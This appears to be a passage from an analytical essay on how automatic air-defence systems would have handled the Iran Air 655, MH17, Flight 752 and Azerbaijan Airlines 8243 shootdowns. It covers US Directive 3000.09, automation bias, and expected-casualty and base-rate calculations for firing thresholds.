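Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military operators to perform this task differently from the public, but a later experiment suggests that they might. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

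The finding is encouraging, but much depends on what soldiers learn. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had military training, which had taught them to trust the system. Students at an academy for future officers are also not typical of the people who operate radar. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that senior officers' decisions about how to use AI can cause harm even if individual operators are not biased, and suggests studying this with teams in a laboratory.

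The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey did not fear being killed, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They had no captain waiting for an answer and no colleagues urging a different one. They could not ask for another radar reading or wait to see what the aircraft did next. They saw an aircraft in every round, whereas a real operator may watch harmless traffic for months. It is hard to say how these differences would change the results. Fear might make an operator rely more on the machine's identification, but knowing that passengers could be aboard might make him question it.

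A direct test of Arkin's claim would give the same radar tracks to trained crews and to working software, then count the false alarms and misses of each. The tracks would need to include far more airliners than attackers, and some of the airliners should be late, off course or silent on the radio, but the crews would still know that it was a test.

### When defensive weapons may fire automatically

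Militaries already use weapons that can fire without a person approving each target, including Patriot in automatic mode and the close-in guns on warships. The main American policy on them is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. Such a weapon is operator-supervised if an operator can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development begins, and again before troops receive it.

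Much of air defence is exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are "time-critical" or come in overwhelming numbers. These weapons may automatically select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people.

This exemption closely follows the argument from speed, and speed is a sensible reason to allow automatic fire. But the exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so a system meant to stop cruise missiles qualifies even if it might mistake an airliner for one. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Arkin hoped that commanders would sacrifice robots when a target was uncertain, but this exemption makes it easier to field weapons that fire automatically to save them.

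Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests. Their controls must show the system's status clearly, and operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A clearer status display could have helped the officer in Iraq who did not realise or remember that his Patriot batteries were in automatic mode. But the requirement does not guarantee that older equipment will meet it. In December 2024, almost two years after the directive took effect, the sailors on the USS Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing.

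All these weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this can mean that a person decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it by hand. Just Security notes that American diplomats defended the vague wording in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about ethics, law, accountability and security.

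America's allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight", while NATO requires "clear human responsibility". Designers cannot tell from these phrases how many seconds an operator needs or what the screen should show.

The directive also lets a weapon count as semi-autonomous, and so avoid the senior review, when an operator formally selects the target. This can apply even if he almost always accepts the computer's identification. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That could bring identification software under closer scrutiny before a crew has to rely on it.

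A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July and may since have changed some of the 2023 rules. American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. The Pentagon must also report waivers of the senior review, which the deputy secretary can grant for "urgent military need". In July a Senate panel approved further rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

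The Pentagon wants to buy defences against drones more quickly. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo meant to reform the department's lengthy approval process for such weapons. A month earlier, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that the department's AI projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition. Faster approval could save lives at bases under drone attack. Near an airport, where airliners fly low and slowly, the risk would outweigh that benefit if the time were saved by cutting tests of whether the weapon can tell airliners from drones.

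## What an automatic system would have done in each case

Nobody appears to have tested identification software on the tracks of the airliners shot down by missiles. But investigators recorded enough about some of these flights to suggest what an automatic system would have done. That depends heavily on how much of the decision its designers automate.

### Three designs

A firing machine applies the written rules to each track and launches a missile when the track meets them, unless somebody stops it. An advising machine estimates what the aircraft is and displays the estimate to the crew, who decide whether to fire. A blocking machine lets people identify the aircraft and decide whether to fire, but prevents a launch if it finds evidence of a civil flight, such as a civil transponder code. For a fair comparison, each machine has the same sensors and orders as the real crew.

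Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said in August 2025 that he wanted missile defence systems to identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor" (Defense One, 2025). He hoped they would become trustworthy enough to destroy threats without involving a human.

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was fairly close to this design, although soldiers still had to agree to fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough on their own to cause that loss, though other systems might have prevented it.

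### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes is the easiest case to test because the ship's tapes preserve the data an automatic system would have used. They show an aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots and sending a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew were reporting an F-14 in a dive. An automatic system using the same data would not have made that mistake.

We can only infer whether an automatic system would have held fire, because that depends on its firing rule as well as its data. The standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor gave the same label to an Iranian C-130 transport that took off from Bandar Abbas as the ship was launching its missiles. According to the Department of Defense report, the orders also let a captain fire in self-defence if an aircraft kept approaching after a warning and, "in your judgement", an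 attack was imminent.

A programmer cannot copy a captain's judgement into software and would have to replace it with something measurable, such as distance. Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. A machine with that rule would have launched about two minutes earlier than he did, even with correct data. If the programmer had also required a descent or a military code, the machine would have let the airliner pass. *Machine Failing* uses the Vincennes as one of four case studies of how a disconnect between military users and software developers contributes to accidents. By choosing the firing rule, the developers would have made the captain's most important decision months in advance.

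Outsiders cannot apply the complete 1988 rules, because censors blacked out a further criterion for identifying commercial aircraft in General Crist's endorsement. The published orders do list steps for a ship to take after an unanswered radio call, such as locking on with fire-control radar, firing flares, flashing searchlights and firing warning shots. Software would not have skipped any of these steps, but an airliner would not normally have detected the radar, and the other steps would probably have achieved little. Visibility that morning was only 8 to 10 miles, so the pilot would have had trouble seeing a flare before reaching the distance at which Rogers felt he had to fire.

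An advisory system could have searched the timetable better than the sailor did by converting the times and allowing for a delay. The match would have been easy to find because the next scheduled civil departure from Bandar Abbas that day was at 0910Z, more than two hours later.

It is less clear that Rogers would have taken the advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that automation bias has harmed bystanders. Here the machine would have been right, so a bias towards trusting it would have helped the passengers. But when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers acknowledged the suggestion without acting on it, and he could have treated a line of text the same way.

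An automatic system able to block the launch would almost certainly have done so. The civil code, the climb and the position inside the airway are all on the tapes, and the flight was in the timetable. Rogers might then have overridden the block if he could, because he believed an F-14 was about to attack. But if the system had first shown him the reasons for the block, he would have had the correct height and code in front of him while others were shouting the wrong ones.

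The block would also have added a step to a firing sequence the crew were already struggling with, and in a real attack that extra step could have led to the loss of the ship.

### MH17

The launcher in eastern Ukraine could recognise only its own side's military aircraft and marked everything else as "foe". An automatic system that followed this label would have fired at any airliner within range, and many crossed the area that day.

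A programmer could include the target check that the District Court of The Hague described, but the launcher had no data that could distinguish an airliner from a military transport at the same height.

An advisory system might have done somewhat better by using air traffic figures. Most aircraft at that height were probably airliners, so "probably civil" would have been a sensible starting estimate for any large aircraft flying a straight course at 10 kilometres. But somebody would have had to supply the figures, and the separatists might have configured the system to assume Ukrainian transports instead.

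A system that blocked launches only when it found evidence of a civil flight would have allowed the launch at MH17, because the launcher's own equipment would have given it no such evidence. A receiver for civil transponder signals would probably have changed that. The opposite rule, which blocks every launch until the crew has evidence that the target is military, would have saved MH17. But it would also have made a launcher operating alone nearly useless against high-flying aircraft, so its users would have had a strong reason to switch the rule off.

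### Flight 752

By Iran's account, the operator near Tehran needed permission to fire and could not get through to ask for it. An automatic system that followed this rule exactly would not have fired without that permission. Of the four cases, this is the one where strictly following the written rules would most clearly have saved the passengers.

Commanders probably would not have barred a machine from firing without an answer over the radio, because an enemy could then disable the launcher by jamming the link. A commander expecting an American attack might well have let the machine fire on its own whenever the link failed.

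An automatic system would have relied on the misaligned radar and counted the airliner's false direction as evidence of an attack, so it could still have misidentified the aircraft even without a crew's fear. The misalignment did not hide the steady climb, so a rule that gave more weight to height than to direction might have identified the aircraft correctly. Iran has not published enough of the launcher's data to test this.

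Software normally treats similar tracks the same way. So if the launcher was already operating, as the Government of Canada believed and Iran denies, an automatic system that would have fired at flight 752 would probably also have fired at Qatar Airways 491, which left on a similar path more than an hour earlier.

This consistency would make a bad rule more dangerous than one bad operator, but also easier to discover. Before deploying the machine, testers could replay a morning of ordinary departures, rotate the radar picture by various angles and count how many airliners it fired at.

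An advisory system with the same radar would have shown the operator an unidentified object approaching from the southwest. He already believed this, and confirmation based on the same faulty measurement would have made him more confident. To be useful, the system would have had to check the launcher's alignment against the positions of known airliners.

Whether an automatic block would have worked depends on how the system received the airliner's identity. If air traffic controllers had sent the airliner's position, it would not have matched the launcher's misaligned track, and the block would have failed. If the launcher had queried the transponder itself, the misalignment would have rotated the reply and the radar echo by the same angle, so they would still have matched and the block would have worked. This is an inference from geometry, and nobody outside Iran knows whether the launcher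 had equipment to query a civil transponder.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The crew, orders and radar data are all unknown in this case, so any account of what an automatic system would have done is mostly guesswork. It is not certain that a person made the mistake. If an automatic system switched from a drone to the airliner, this is a case of automation making the mistake.

A system that fired automatically at slow, low objects without a friendly military code could easily have targeted an airliner near Grozny airport. A system that only advised the crew might have detected that the radar echo was much stronger than a drone's. This advice would have been most useful if the crew had mistaken the airliner for a drone, but it would not have helped if they were aiming at a real drone and the missile went astray.

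A blocking machine could have dealt with both possibilities by forbidding any launch that would take a missile close to a known airliner. It would have needed a working link to Grozny's controllers, who knew that flight 8243 was there and worked for the same country as the missile crew. The rule would also have stopped the crew from shooting at drones near the airliner, and a drone's operator could exploit that.

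### An attacker posing as an airliner

A rule that blocks launches against aircraft showing civil signs works best while the enemy does not know about it. Suppose 95 of every 100 airliners send a civil code and stay in their corridor, while only one attacker in 100 does both. If there are equal numbers of airliners and attackers, an aircraft that does both is 95 times as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. Once the enemy learns that these signs prevent a launch, 90 of every 100 attackers may copy them. The ratio then falls to 95 to 90, and the signs barely help to tell airliners from attackers.

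The Americans in the Gulf had reason to worry about this, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes. A message from the American defence attaché's office in Muscat, filed with the Department of Defense inquiry, is headed "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks" (transponder replies). A block would also let through the disguised suicide attack that the standing orders warned about.

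Designers could make deception harder by relying on signs that an attacker cannot easily fake. For the first three minutes of Iran Air 655's flight, the consoles on the Vincennes took the aircraft's height from its transponder. After that, the ship's radar measured the height directly. Shortly before impact, the transponder gave 12,900 feet and the radar about 13,500, close enough for each to support the other. A false height transmitted by an attacker would not match the radar's measurement.

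The best way to confirm that an aircraft is civilian may be to ask a controller who watched it take off and is talking to the pilot. Near Tehran and Grozny, the controllers were on the same side as the missile crews. At Bandar Abbas they worked for Iran, whose aircraft the Americans feared, and they might have helped with the deception in a real attack. The same system for blocking launches based on controllers' reports could therefore be fairly safe for a country defending its own cities but quite risky for a foreign warship.

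A block could also lapse when an aircraft leaves its route or dives towards the defender. But an attacker could imitate an airliner until it was too close for the defender to stop it. Rogers testified that his missiles became less effective within ten miles, a distance an aircraft covers in about 95 seconds at 380 knots.

An automatic block on firing that relies on transponder signals would not protect an airliner whose transponder is off. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes the same weakness in identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and adds that jamming can also defeat them.

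### When firing costs fewer lives

All three machines need a standard for how much evidence justifies firing. One way to set it is to minimise the expected number of deaths.

Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Let *C* be the number of people who will die if the crew hits a civil aircraft, and *M* the number expected to die if the crew holds fire on an attacker. Firing costs (1 − *p*) × *C* expected deaths, and holding fire costs *p* × *M*. Firing is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

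*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

Iran Air 655 had 290 people aboard, and the attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors. With these figures the threshold is 290 / 327, or 0.89, so the crew should be at least 89 per cent sure that the aircraft is attacking before firing. If holding fire on an attacker would lead to 200 deaths, the threshold falls to 290 / 490, or 0.59.

*M* has to include the chance that the attack fails. Good close-in defences lower *M*, so a ship with them can wait for stronger evidence before firing its long-range missiles. On 3 July one of the Vincennes's two close-in guns was out of order, which raised *M* a little.

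The thresholds are higher in the other cases if the danger to the defenders was small. If letting a military transport pass over eastern Ukraine would have led to ten deaths later, the crew should have been 97 per cent sure before firing on MH17, which carried 298 people. If a cruise missile near Tehran would have killed only a launcher crew of four, the threshold for flight 752 would have been 98 per cent. If it would have killed 50 people in a building, the threshold would have been 78 per cent. These values of *M* are invented, and a real crew would rarely know what an attacker was aiming at.

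The formula also gives every life equal weight, which a navy might not accept. If the Americans had counted each sailor as five passengers, the 37 deaths would have counted as 185 and the threshold would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.61. Programmers would have to choose such a weight, or adopt one without noticing. A captain makes the same choice, but it isn't written in code that others can check afterwards.

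If a crew can safely wait another 20 seconds, it should usually do so even when *p* is above the threshold, because the aircraft may turn or answer. On the Vincennes, 17 seconds passed between Rogers turning the key and the first missile leaving. A faster, automated launch would have let him wait for most of that time and still fire at the same distance.

### How likely an attack was before the evidence

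To find *p*, the machine multiplies the odds given by the base rate by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely an attacker is than an airliner to produce that evidence. A probability of 0.89 equals odds of 7.8 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile, and 0.59 equals odds of 1.45 to 1.

Fogarty's report lists ten scheduled civil flights from Bandar Abbas on 3 July. F-14s had flown one patrol a day for the previous eight days. If every F-14 counts as hostile, the starting odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 10. Raising those odds to 7.8 to 1 requires evidence that is 78 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is civil, and raising them to 1.45 to 1 requires evidence that is 14.5 times as likely.

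Other ways of counting the same traffic give very different answers. The ten flights include three entries for flight 236, all leaving at 12:40 local time for different cities, which looks like one aircraft making several stops. Two other flight numbers each appear twice, so only six airliners may have taken off that day. Iran Air 655 was the only one of the ten due to leave before 0910Z and the only one flying across the Gulf. F-14 patrols had begun at 0700Z on three of the previous four days. An aircraft flying out over the water at 0647Z was about as likely to be an F-14 as an airliner.

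| What the machine counts | Starting odds, hostile to civil | Evidence needed to fire if *M* is 37 | Evidence needed to fire if *M* is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten listed flights and one F-14 patrol a day | 1 to 10 | 78-fold | 14.5-fold |
| Six probable take-offs and one patrol a day | 1 to 6 | 47-fold | 8.7-fold |
| One airliner and one likely patrol that morning | About 1 to 1 | 7.8-fold | 1.45-fold |
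| Aircraft that American ships had challenged in the past month | 125 to 2 | None, unless the evidence favours "civil" 8-fold | None, unless the evidence favours "civil" 43-fold |

The calculation is the same in all four rows, and a person has to choose which aircraft to count, however fast the computer is. The last row is a poor choice, because it counts aircraft that the ships had challenged, and those already looked suspicious. The count for that morning is the most relevant, because it uses the time and direction of the flight.

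But even that count includes every F-14 as an attacker, and none of the eight patrols is known to have attacked a ship. If one F-14 in ten would have attacked during the gun battle, the odds of an attacker against an airliner return to 1 to 10, and firing would again require 78-fold or 14.5-fold evidence. Shooting down an F-14 that was only on patrol would also kill people, but far fewer than shooting down an airliner. The battle must have made an attack more likely than on an ordinary day, though nobody can say by how much.

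The correct evidence on 3 July could hardly have been that strong. An attacker would probably have ignored the warnings, but so might a busy airline pilot, so the silence might have roughly doubled the odds that the aircraft was hostile. The direct approach meant little, because the ship was almost underneath the airway. The climb and the civil code pointed to an airliner. The crew also seem not to have used one weak clue that it was an airliner. Iranian fighters had recently begun patrolling in pairs, with 25 such patrols between 2 and 15 June, while an operator on the Vincennes had determined that this track was a single aircraft. The clue is weak because the F-14s may have flown alone.

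A military code and a dive towards the ship, on the other hand, could easily have raised the odds of an attack more than 14.5-fold, and perhaps more than 78-fold. On these figures, the crew's errors mattered a great deal. Admiral Crowe's view was that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way without them, but that is true only if the odds of an attack were already high, as the label "assumed enemy" implied.

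The right starting odds can also change within days, as they did in Iraq in 2003, where Brookings notes that allied forces quickly gained control of the air. A machine set up for the first night of a war would soon need new figures. Near Grozny, the starting odds favoured a drone. If Putin was right that Russian forces were tracking three drones, and flight 8243 was the only airliner nearby, the odds that any one of the four tracks was a drone were 3 to 1. With 67 people aboard and five deaths expected from a drone, the crew should have fired only at odds above 13.4 to 1. To raise the odds that far, the evidence would have needed to be only about 4.5 times as likely to come from a drone as from an airliner.

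### Two false alarms a week

An automatic system that misidentified one airliner in 1,000 as an attacker would have raised almost two false alarms among the 1,775 commercial flights that passed through Oman's control centre in one week of July 1988. At that rate, it would have raised about 92 a year.

With a firing machine, each of those alarms could mean a destroyed airliner. With an advising machine, crews who wrongly accepted one alarm in 100 would still shoot down about one airliner a year. A blocking machine that recognised 49 of every 50 airliners would reduce 92 launches to about two, provided its failures were independent of the false alarms. In practice the two would often be linked, since an airliner with a broken transponder is both more likely to look hostile and less likely to trigger the block.

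A firing machine would need an error rate of about one in 920,000 to raise only one false alarm in ten years of such traffic. Testing could hardly confirm that rate. If a machine makes no errors in *n* trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 / *n*. The testers would therefore need nearly 2.8 million airliner tracks without a false alarm, or about 30 years of traffic at the Gulf's 1988 level. They could collect tracks faster by recording flights around the world, but few of those flights would be late, silent and heading for a warship in the middle of a battle.
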